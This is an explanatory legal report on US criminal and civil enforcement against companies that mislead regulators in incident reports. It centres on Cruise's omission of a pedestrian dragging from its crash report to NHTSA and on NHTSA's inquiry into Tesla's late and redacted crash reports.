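# Criminal enforcement against firms that mislead regulators about AI incidents

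## Incident reports, false statements and the crimes that cover them

When a self-driving car hits someone, or another autonomous system fails in a way that matters to the public, the company that runs it often has to file an incident report with a regulator. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have had to file such reports for decades. Companies that run driverless cars now do too, and some US states have begun to require similar reports from companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company that lies in such a report can commit a federal crime. In November 2024 Cruise, a driverless car company in San Francisco, admitted to committing one by filing a crash report that omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Few prosecutions have concerned AI so far, so most of the evidence on what they achieve comes from older cases in other industries.

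Regulators rely on these reports because they often have little other evidence. The company has the logs and video, and employs the engineers who can interpret them. A bystander may have seen the car hit a person, but only the company can say what the software detected and why the car moved off again. When a model fails on a company's own servers, there may be no outside witness.

Reporting can go wrong in four ways. Suppose a company operates delivery robots, and a rule requires it to report every collision within one day.

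- No report: a robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and the company files nothing.
- A late report: the company files six weeks afterwards.
- A report that omits a key fact: the company describes the collision on time, but not that the robot then reversed over the man.
- A reading of the rule under which no report is due: the company's lawyers decide that "collision" means contact with another vehicle, and a pedestrian is not a vehicle.

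A firm that files late or not at all is underreporting, and one that leaves the reversing out of its report is misdescribing the incident. A firm may also file nothing because its lawyers concluded that no report was required, and whether anyone committed a crime can depend on that legal theory.

### Five federal offences

US prosecutors have five main charges for this kind of conduct. The elements below come from the statutes and from jury instructions, such as the Ninth Circuit's *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency*. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

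| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | State of mind | Longest usual prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, § 1001 | A false statement or document, or concealment by a trick or scheme, that is material to a matter before a federal agency | Knowing and willful | 5 years |
| False records, § 1519 | Altering, destroying, concealing or falsifying a record, document or object that stores information | Knowing, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation | 20 years |
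| Obstruction of agency proceedings, § 1505 | Obstructing a proceeding already pending before an agency, or trying to | Awareness of the proceeding and a corrupt purpose | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States, § 371 | An agreement between two or more people to obstruct an agency's work by deceit, and one act to carry it out | Intent to deceive or cheat | 5 years |
| Wire fraud, § 1343 | A scheme to get money or property through material falsehoods, using an interstate wire such as an email | Intent to deceive and cheat | 20 years |

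The false-statement offence is the most general. A person makes a false statement "willfully" if they know that it is untrue and that making it is unlawful; the Ninth Circuit adds that no evil motive is necessary. A statement is material if it could have influenced the agency, whether or not it did. Under the instruction in Just Security's *Modern Federal Jury Instructions Criminal P 36.01 False Statements* (2022), it makes no difference if the agency already knew the truth. So a company that sends a regulator a false report, and an hour later the video that disproves it, cannot argue in its defence that the regulator was not deceived.

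Prosecutors charged Cruise with the false-record offence instead, which carries four times the prison term and is in some ways easier to prove. The text in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1519* does not require the falsehood to be material, and it covers investigations that someone merely contemplates. According to the Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, obstruction need not be the defendant's main motive, only a substantial one. The offence easily covers a false report that a company writes the day after a serious crash, when everybody expects an investigation.

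The offense requires a record. The Supreme Court held that a fisherman's undersized fish were not the kind of "tangible objects" it covers, and the Ninth Circuit held that moving emails into a "deleted items" folder did not conceal them. An employee who leaves something out on a phone call has not, by that alone, falsified a record.

Obstruction of agency proceedings, the crime of which Uber's former security chief was convicted, requires a proceeding that is already open. Prosecutors have used the charge against a pilot who misdescribed an accident, in the Ninth Circuit case *USA v. Forest Kirst* (2022). Kirst crashed while trying to cross a mountain pass in Alaska. He told investigators that the plane had been climbing through 5,500 to 5,700 feet, but GPS data showed it was more than 1,000 feet lower.

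On appeal, Kirst argued that the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation was not a "proceeding" because the board cannot punish anyone. The court disagreed because the board can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. One judge dissented, reasoning that an agency with no power over the accidents it studies is not administering any law. Neither view helps an agency that only collects reports and has not opened an investigation.

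Conspiracy to defraud the United States, the charge against Boeing, does not require the government to lose money. Under the Ninth Circuit's *11.2 Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, deceiving an agency so that it cannot do its job is enough. The best defence for the lawyers in the robot example comes from the same instruction, under which a person who misunderstands the law in good faith has no intent to defraud, even if the reading is "wrong or even irrational". Disagreeing with the law does not count as misunderstanding it, so the defence fails if the company's emails show that everyone knew the regulator meant pedestrians too.

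Unlike the other crimes in this section, wire fraud protects property. A false report deprives a regulator of information, but the Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud* relies on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that deception alone is not enough and that money or property must be an object of the scheme. The natural victims of wire fraud are customers and investors who paid because the company hid its safety record.

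Prison terms matter little to a company because it cannot be imprisoned. Federal law generally caps a company's fine for a felony at $500,000, the amount Cruise paid, or at twice what the company gained or others lost from the crime, if that is more.

### Silence and half-truths

Companies that mislead regulators usually omit information rather than make false statements, and the law on omissions is less clear than the law on false statements.

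The leading case on concealment under § 1001 is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. David H. Safavian* (2008), which held that silence is a crime under that statute only where a specific rule requires disclosure of the specific fact. Safavian, chief of staff at the agency that manages US government property, took a golf trip to Scotland with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. He sought ethics advice beforehand and later answered an investigator's questions, but never mentioned that he had been helping Abramoff with two government properties. A jury convicted him of concealment, and the D.C. Circuit reversed. Prosecutors had argued that anyone who starts talking to the government must then disclose everything relevant. The court rejected that rule, pointing out that lawyers routinely advise clients to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing, and that the rule would make this advice dangerous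 to follow.

Omitting facts from a required form can be a crime. The Justice Department's archived page *914. Concealment* treats partial disclosure on an application form as possible concealment if the person had a duty to disclose the missing facts. In *USA vs Gregory Craig* (2019), a prosecution of a Washington lawyer over public relations work for Ukraine, the trial judge found such a duty in a statute, the forms that implement it, and an agency's focused questions. A jury then acquitted Craig, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. *Less Isn't Always More* (2019), from the law firm Orrick, still advised companies to check even voluntary disclosures for gaps.

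Cruise's report had to describe events after the crash as well as the crash itself, and it left out the dragging. That is why the omission could make the report false, though Cruise admitted this rather than contesting it in court. Much therefore depends on how a regulator words its form. A company that leaves out later events is more likely to have made a false statement if the form says "Describe what the system did in the ten minutes after the incident" than if it says only "Describe the incident", which gives its lawyers room to argue that the report was complete.

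In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a law against making "any false statement" to a particular federal agency does not cover statements that are misleading but true. One example of such a statement, from the argument, was a surgeon saying "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. When the bank failed and the agency tried to collect, he said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether his words, in context, were actually false.

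That ruling interpreted § 1014, but the false-statement offence in § 1001 also centres on the word "false", and the D.C. Circuit had already called literal truth a complete defence to Safavian's § 1001 charges. It held, too, that he should have been allowed an expert to testify that contracting professionals take "doing business" with an agency to mean holding a contract. Engineers similarly use many words in specialised senses.

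Literal truth is a weaker defense under other statutes. For obstruction of agency proceedings, Congress defined "corruptly" to include making a misleading statement or withholding information. The law firm Cadwalader, in *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability*, expected *Thompson* to change jury instructions on half-truths more broadly, but the Ninth Circuit's wire fraud instruction still included half-truth language after a March 2026 revision.

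### How a company commits a crime

Because a company has no mind of its own, courts attribute its employees' intent to it. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 overview, *Corporate Criminal Liability*, explains that under federal law a company is guilty when an employee or agent commits a crime within the scope of the job, intending at least in part to benefit the company. The company is guilty even if it had ordered the employee not to do it. Many states have narrower rules and may require that senior managers took part.

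This rule seems very harsh. One compliance officer who makes one report misleading to spare the company trouble can make the company criminally liable. The employee usually faces charges as well.

The rule works badly when no single person has the guilty knowledge. Suppose the engineer saw the robot reverse over the man, but the lawyer who wrote the report did not know this. The lawyer did not lie, and the engineer made no statement. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is uncertain whether a court may combine the two and conclude that the company knew. *Thompson*-style arguments about wording do not arise here. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021), an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because the law depends on finding one guilty employee and automated decisions may not have one. An incident summary that software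 drafts and nobody checks would be such a hard case.

The one exception to the need for a guilty mind is in some public-welfare laws, chiefly the food and drug statute. Under these laws, an executive with the authority to prevent a violation can be guilty without having known of it. The exception does not apply to any of the five offences in the table.

### How the cases end

When prosecutors pursue a company, the case rarely goes to trial. The company usually pleads guilty or makes one of two main kinds of deal. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge in court and drop it after a set period if the company keeps its promises. In a non-prosecution agreement, they agree not to pursue a charge in return for payments and reforms. Either kind can spare the company a conviction and the loss of licences or government contracts that may follow.

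Prosecutors choose among these outcomes by weighing factors such as how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company disclosed it before being caught, and how much it cooperated. The outcome can change repeatedly, as it did for Boeing. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a running record of the case, lists a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021, a finding of breach in 2024, then a plea deal that the judge rejected, and finally a non-prosecution agreement in 2025 and the dismissal of the charge.

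Some agreements and pleas require an outside monitor, an independent person or firm that checks for a few years whether the company is keeping its promises and reports to prosecutors. Without a monitor, the company reports on itself. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a three-year agreement that required Cruise to send prosecutors annual reports on its own reforms, even though its offense was submitting a false report.

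An agency can impose civil penalties, or sue for them, without a criminal charge. It normally has to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred, and often need not show that anyone meant to deceive. Civil penalties are therefore the usual response to a missing or late report.

Unless a specific statute makes failure to report a crime, as the law on medical devices does, a company that files nothing is hard to prosecute. It has made no false statement, falsified no record and, if no proceeding is open, obstructed none. Prosecutors could still try to prove concealment, but § 1001 requires a "trick, scheme, or device", and some courts have required an affirmative act. A company that files on time but leaves out the worst part gives prosecutors a report in its own name that they can use as evidence.

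The threat of prosecution is meant to get honest reports, and it may make a company check its account, include the reversing robot and correct the record when the video turns up. But it may also lead the company's lawyers to file the shortest report the form allows, read the rule narrowly, or decide that the incident was never reportable. We have to look to the cases to see which of these responses companies choose, and whether the choice depends on how likely a regulator is to find out anyway.

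## Cruise: the crash report that left out the dragging of a pedestrian

Cruise filed its crash report on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. General Motors had bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of it when the crash happened. Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco and wanted to run more. It already had a meeting scheduled for the morning after the crash to discuss this expansion with the director of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

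Most of the public evidence comes from the Justice Department's November 2024 announcement of the case, which summarises what Cruise admitted, and from a much longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The firm's lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Where Cruise and the regulators remember a meeting differently, the report relies more on what Cruise's staff remembered and wrote to each other.

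### The crash and the second movement

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing against the light at Fifth and Market Streets when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but ran her over, then stopped with her underneath.

After stopping, the car moved again because its software had classed the impact as a side collision and had not detected that anyone was under the car. Cruise cars normally pulled out of traffic after a side collision. The car drove toward the side of the road at about 7 miles per hour, dragging the pedestrian more than 20 feet. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped when it sensed interference with a tire, because its programming let it travel up to 100 feet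 or a full block to find a safe place.

Police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault for the collision, and Cruise's staff kept focusing on that for weeks. But no human driver contributed to the dragging, and other Cruise cars might have dragged someone the same way, so Cruise eventually recalled 950 of its driving systems.

### What Cruise knew by morning

The first news stories blamed Cruise for the whole collision, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved the stories wrong, and its executives spent the night trying to correct them. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Communications staff drafted a line for reporters, not yet knowing it was misleading, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

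Other people were also learning of the dragging. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two or three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and photographed the trail. An operator on Cruise's remote assistance team, which monitors the cars from Arizona, later told a colleague that "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview that operator, and Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation could not determine exactly what the remote team saw.

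At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from the car's data that it had moved a second time, and he posted his conclusion in a Slack channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 meeting where it was discussed. At 6:25 the chief operating officer messaged Vogt and other senior leaders, and three minutes later staff received a link to the full 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras, which showed the drag. At 6:45 the leaders considered amending what they had told the press but decided against it because, as one employee recalled, editing an agreed statement would hurt their credibility. The communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published it.

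So more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the drag before the company briefed any regulator.

### What Cruise had to report

The most important regulator in the criminal case was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety. In June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive by themselves, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. A driverless car's crash had to be reported if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and somebody was hurt or something was damaged.

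NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its September 2024 settlement with Cruise, sets out the reporting duties that applied at the time of the crash, before NHTSA amended them in 2025. A company had to file a report within one calendar day of learning of the crash and update it on the tenth day. If it later learned anything new and material, it had to file another update by the fifteenth of the following month. The form asked for a narrative with "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A company that broke these rules was liable for a civil penalty, and each day counted as a separate violation.

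Without such an order, NHTSA relies on chance to learn of incidents. Two weeks after the crash, it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and listed four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and NHTSA knew of the other two only from social media posts.

### The one-day report

NHTSA agreed to a video call at 10:30 that morning. Six Cruise employees met beforehand to prepare, and according to the notes of that meeting, the deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and something Cruise would need to explain. They drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it and chose to play the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball", but they did not plan to raise the subject themselves. Cruise's staff described this approach as letting the video speak for itself.

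The video didn't play properly. The director of systems integrity was sharing it from his home computer, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants told Quinn Emanuel that on one attempt he paused it just after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. During the call, either he or a regulator (accounts differ) remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath.

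A Cruise lawyer who had been on the call messaged a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He wrote that Cruise would send the complete version and that he expected questions about it. In the team's talking points, someone marked the question about the movement "[Not discussed]".

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. At 2:37 p.m. it filed the one-day report, whose narrative ended without the drag.

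A paralegal wrote the report. He told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the drag. At 11:30 he sent his draft to the deputy general counsel and the communications director, who had to approve it under company policy, and to his own supervisor. The deputy general counsel had called the movement the biggest issue a few hours before, and the supervisor, a lawyer, had just written that the video cut out too early. The draft came back with changes, but nobody discussed adding the drag. The Nissan was now described as having "deflected" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, not "launched" her, and a line about the car having no damage was gone.

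So the paralegal did not know about the drag, but two of the people who received his draft did.

Cruise also briefed the DMV that day, and the two sides still disagree about whether the DMV saw the full video. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Nearly all the Cruise participants said that they had played the whole video, though with the same connection trouble, and a forensic examination of the engineer's computer could not settle the question. The DMV eventually learned about the dragging from another government agency. Later that day, at 3:30 p.m., Cruise met the city's transport agency, police and fire department, and the video played without problems. An official soon asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and the group watched the video as many as half a dozen times. One Cruise employee, who was also seeing it for the first time, described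 the moment as a "jolt of lightning".

### A month without a correction

Cruise had many chances to correct the report. On 6 October *Forbes* published a local politician's account of the dragging, after Cruise had decided not to answer the reporter's questions. In the ten-day report, filed on 10 or 11 October, Cruise still stated that there were "no updates related to this incident since the original submission". The same paralegal had asked colleagues on Slack whether there was anything new, particularly about the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there wasn't, referring to her condition, but the paralegal took this to mean there was nothing new at all. Company policy let him file without review if he thought nothing had changed.

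That was probably honest confusion, but this is harder to say of Cruise's conduct after 13 October. On a call that day, a NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had discovered the car's movement only by watching the video, and that this worried many people there. Cruise's prepared talking points for the call complained that an investigation would be "punitive" and would damage its reputation. Cruise took three more weeks to correct the record.

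The DMV suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver on 24 October. An employee then asked why the NHTSA report had left out the second movement, adding that it seemed deliberate. A lawyer drafted a reply for management, stating that the purpose of the reports was to notify NHTSA of a crash and that Cruise had done so in line with its "usual practice". His boss approved the draft, but management never used it.

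GM forced Cruise to correct its crash report. After talking to GM, Cruise's chief legal officer read the one-day report for the first time and asked for a complete one. The lawyer who had drafted the reply still thought a complete report was unnecessary because a recall notice would soon disclose the dragging. GM pressed again, and on 3 November, 31 days after the original report, Cruise told NHTSA in a crash report that its car had pulled the woman forward.

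### Bad judgment or intent

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. It argued mainly that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly upload the footage to one regulator on the day, play it repeatedly to the police, and count on none of them talking to the DMV.

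As part of the consent order, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA and found four more that needed extra detail about how the software had behaved, all from low-speed crashes without serious injury. This offers some further support for the view that Cruise's narratives were routinely thin, which would make the October omission look more like a habit than a plan. Such a habit would still be a problem, because it meant describing what other people had done in a crash and saying less about the software, which NHTSA had set up its crash-reporting order to learn about.

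Some of the evidence points the other way. Quinn Emanuel heard second-hand accounts that a Cruise participant in the DMV meeting was relieved afterwards that the officials had missed the dragging, and that the company had "dodged a bullet". The law firm answered that relief does not prove anyone had intended to deceive the officials. That is true, but it does suggest that somebody realised the regulators had missed the dragging and did not tell them.

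Dan Luu, a software engineer who published a condensed version of the investigation, thought the conduct it condemned was normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most large tech companies. If he is right, other software companies are likely to handle their first serious incident report similarly.

In November 2024 Cruise nonetheless admitted the false-record offence, which requires an intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding ten months earlier, and no trial tested either version. One possible explanation is the word "influence". An employee who wrote or approved the narrative to focus NHTSA on the Nissan could have meant to influence the investigation without planning to hide the dragging permanently. A simpler explanation is that Cruise had good reasons to settle, whatever it believed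 about its employees' intent. The Justice Department's announcement does not identify which employee had the intent.

### Can a report be criminal if the regulator has the video?

NHTSA had the full video 57 minutes before it received Cruise's false report. The report could still be a crime, because the offense does not depend on whether the agency was fooled. The difficulty for a prosecutor would have been persuading a jury about Cruise's intent.

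Cruise would have had a decent defence. The lawyer who reviewed the draft had already written that Cruise would send the complete video and that he expected questions about it, which suggests he was not trying to conceal the dragging. Cruise could also have argued that it misread the form, since some employees told Quinn Emanuel they believed the narrative only had to cover the collision itself. But the form explicitly asked for "post-crash" details, and the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation that week, thought the dragging belonged in the report.

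Officials can miss important details in a video, which is a good practical reason not to let it excuse a false narrative. According to a Cruise executive, the San Francisco mayor's transport adviser noticed the car moving again at a meeting on 3 October but asked nothing about the drag. Several Cruise employees recalled DMV officials looking away from the screen in shock at their meeting that day. Even Cruise's chief legal officer, who sat through the DMV meeting, claimed to have left it without knowing about the drag. An official can use a written narrative to learn which part of the footage to watch. If handing over the recording excused a false summary, a company could bury a failure in hundreds of hours of video or a few million lines of logs, and the regulator would have to find it without help.

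NHTSA discovered the dragging on its own, apparently within days. The false report did limited damage to the investigation because the agency had requested and watched the video. If it had relied on written reports alone, it would have had no official information about the dragging for a month.

### The deal with prosecutors

Under the three-year agreement, Cruise had to pay the fine, send prosecutors yearly reports, cooperate with government investigations and run a safety compliance programme.

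Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* called the punishment relatively light. It was light because Cruise avoided a conviction and an outside monitor, since the fine was already at the usual maximum.

The prosecutors' reasons mostly concerned Cruise's conduct after it was in trouble. It carried out a thorough internal investigation and published the findings, pointed out facts the government would want, handed over some documents that attorney-client privilege would have protected, and made witnesses available. The employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Cruise got no credit for self-disclosure because it told prosecutors about its internal investigation only after hearing that they had opened their own.

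Deals of this kind had become the exception. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), a law firm's annual count, found 75 corporate guilty pleas in 2024 against 14 deferred prosecution agreements and eight non-prosecution agreements. Only two of that year's corporate resolutions explicitly cited timely self-disclosure, and in both, prosecutors brought no charge and made the company give up the profits. A company deciding what to do on the day of a crash could learn from Cruise that cooperating once caught helps. It would learn less about the value of telling the truth at the start, because nobody knows how prosecutors would have treated a prompt correction.

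### Which penalties hurt

The criminal fine was one of the smaller consequences for Cruise, and one of the last. Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024) reported the dismissals and the settlement with the injured woman. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported the utilities commission's penalty, and Fortune's *Cruise LLC* news page reported GM's exit.

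| When | Who acted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| Late October to early November 2023 | Cruise | Stopped driverless service in every city and recalled 950 driving systems |
| By mid-December 2023 | Cruise and GM | Vogt resigned, nine executives were fired and Cruise cut 24 percent of its staff |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
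| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| By November 2024 | The injured woman | Settlement of at least $8 million |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |
| December 2024 | GM | Ended the robotaxi business |

The utilities commission also accused Cruise of withholding the facts about the dragging, in its case for 15 days. The commission's analyst said that Cruise did not mention the dragging or offer a video in a phone call on 3 October, but Cruise's employee said he had offered one and she had declined. Fortune (2024) reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. The final figure was much closer to the offer.

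The three government penalties total about $2.1 million. According to The Verge Today (2024), Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, while its fleet was still out of service. At that rate, its losses equaled the criminal fine about every two and a half hours and all three penalties combined in less than half a day.

The most important consequence for Cruise was losing its permit, which stopped the service in its home city three weeks after the crash. The rest of the collapse followed within two months. The suspension is also the consequence most clearly linked to Cruise's lack of honesty, though that was only part of the reason for it. The DMV said it suspended the permit because the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to a pedestrian, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which made it harder for the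 DMV to judge the cars' safety. Given the first ground, Cruise might have lost its permit for a while even if it had been fully honest.

GM's exit from robotaxis is even harder to attribute to the false report. GM had forecast that Cruise would bring in $1 billion in revenue by 2025, and a year after the crash Cruise had barely returned to supervised driving in Phoenix and Dallas. But Fortune's headline on the closure noted that every American carmaker except Tesla had given up on robotaxis, and the others had not left the dragging of a pedestrian out of a crash report.

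The criminal case added very little to Cruise's punishment, but it produced an admission that went further than the company's own investigation and does not appear in the civil settlement with NHTSA. It also gave other companies notice, whether or not they heeded it, that an incomplete crash report can be a felony as well as a paperwork violation. The possibility of prosecution may also explain some of Cruise's later openness, such as its waiver of privilege, but not the investigation itself, which Cruise commissioned the day after the DMV's suspension.

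In the messages that Quinn Emanuel quotes from the first days after the crash, Cruise's employees worry about headlines, hostile officials and the permit, but do not seem to worry about prosecution. Pressure from GM finally got the report corrected. In 2015 GM had admitted that it failed to disclose a deadly defect to the public and to its federal regulator, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. It paid $900 million, 1,800 times Cruise's fine, and spent three years under an independent monitor. Insurance Journal (2018) linked the case to 124 deaths. Quinn Emanuel does not explain why GM pressed for the correction, so we can't conclude that GM had learned from that case and that Cruise, which largely ran itself, had not. By November any parent company would have wanted the record fixed.

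### What became of the agreement

The Justice Department's announcement named no individual defendants, and no charges against Cruise employees have become public since. Eleven people involved directly or indirectly in the briefings to regulators left the company, and no other personal consequences are known. A federal court in Michigan also dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers in a suit by shareholders who accused them of exaggerating Cruise's technology, according to GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss (*GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action*, 2026).

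GM announced the end of the robotaxi business less than a month after Cruise signed with prosecutors. Cruise still had to report every year on the safety compliance of a service it no longer ran. The NHTSA settlement binds any successor to Cruise, and GM had promised to support it. The settlement's two-year base term ended in September 2026, though NHTSA could extend it by up to a year.

The deferred prosecution agreement runs until November 2027 unless prosecutors end it sooner, and there is no public sign that they have. GM's own agreement ended in the usual way. In 2018 prosecutors told the judge that GM had complied, and she dismissed the case two days later.

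## Tesla: late and incomplete crash reports without a prosecution

Tesla files most of the reports that NHTSA receives about crashes involving driver assistance, so it is the obvious company to check for any effect of the Cruise case on how other companies report. There is little sign of one. In August 2025, nine months after Cruise admitted its crime, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. The agency does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a penalty since, and prosecutors have announced no charge.

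Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving, and a human must supervise both. Since June 2025 it has also run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. According to heise's *US authority investigates*, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the more than 2,600 driver-assistance crash reports since 2021. NHTSA attributes this partly to the size of Tesla's fleet, so the total is not evidence that its cars crash more often than others.

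### The late reports

Tesla had to report most of the crashes in question within one or five days of learning about them. According to NHTSA (2025), it reported them several months or more after they happened, many in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. Tesla told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), an October letter to Tesla, lists 123 reports that looked late, about 5 percent of Tesla's total. It also gives a fuller explanation for the delays. Communication modules in some cars had apparently malfunctioned, and some of the data sources Tesla used to detect crashes had missed them. When Tesla noticed these problems, it began searching its older data for crashes it should have reported.

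A data problem does not explain every delay, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash by any route. In some of the 123 reports, Tesla had named its source as an employee, an engineering review or the National Transportation Safety Board. If Tesla had learned of a crash this way months earlier, the faulty data feed would not excuse the late report. NHTSA asked when Tesla first heard of each crash.

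If Tesla's account is true, the batch was a correction, and NHTSA learned of the delays because Tesla filed the reports. A heavy penalty might then encourage other companies to leave old crashes unreported, but without any penalty the deadline becomes easy to ignore. NHTSA can choose from a wide range of penalties between these extremes. The maximum is $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, 123 reports that were each six months late would come to more than $600 million, but the law caps a related series of violations at about $139 million.

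### The order after June 2025

NHTSA had relaxed its crash-reporting order two months before it opened the inquiry. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened the reporting deadlines and extended the order to April 2028, although some people had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The order still covers crashes in which driving automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

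| Result of the crash | Car that drives itself | Car with driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist hit, or an airbag deployed | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the car crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

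If a Tesla on Autopilot hits a barrier and is towed away, Tesla does not have to report the crash unless an airbag deployed or someone was hurt badly enough to go to hospital.

A company in Cruise's position would now have five days to write its first report, so it could less easily excuse an incomplete report by saying it didn't yet know the facts. But it would no longer have to file the ten-day update, in which Cruise stated that it had nothing to add. It would still have to file a monthly update for new information.

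The changes to the order do not help Tesla with its old reports. NHTSA can still enforce the earlier versions, and a report that is several months late would miss both the old and new deadlines.

### Crashes that Tesla did not report

The inquiry also covers crashes that Tesla may not have reported at all. In the first version of its letter, dated 25 September 2025, NHTSA demanded a list of every reportable crash since August 2021 that Tesla knew about from customers' claims and had not reported. Two weeks later the agency replaced the letter, dropping that demand and asking instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when Tesla's own data do not support the allegation. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver.

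This was a significant retreat, because a description of company policy carries much less risk for Tesla than a list would have. A complete list would have been close to a signed admission of violations, and an incomplete one could have been a false statement.

The order may have a gap on unsupported allegations. A company has notice of a crash once it receives alleged facts from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified them. But the definition of notice lists deaths, injuries and airbags, and does not mention whether the driving system was on. Tesla's lawyers could argue that the company may rely on its own data to determine that, and so need not report a crash if a customer claims Autopilot was driving but the car's logs show otherwise. NHTSA might well reject this reading, but a company that held it in good faith would be hard to prosecute.

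Relying on the car's data is riskiest after the most severe crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal warned NHTSA in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. They cited a report that this had happened in several fatal crashes.

Tesla sent NHTSA an initial response on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the response secret permanently, so the public does not know how the company explained the four deaths or the late reports.

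### Redacted crash narratives

Tesla also keeps the public from seeing much of what it does report. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA receives the full text either way, and it tells companies to mark only the specific words that need protection. But Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla, found that Tesla had blacked out the narrative in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance reports every year. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs.

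Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its systems, The Drive reported. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the records, and in March 2026 a federal judge mostly accepted Tesla's position on the narratives, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). This was partly because NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's requests for secrecy and Tesla had come to rely on that. The judge did not accept NHTSA's justification for withholding the field on operating conditions or the information from other manufacturers.

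Redacting a crash narrative with NHTSA's permission hides it from the public but does not mislead NHTSA, so it differs from what Cruise did. The agency can still read the narrative and ask about it. In March 2026 Tesla sent NHTSA a confidential reply about eight reported crashes, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

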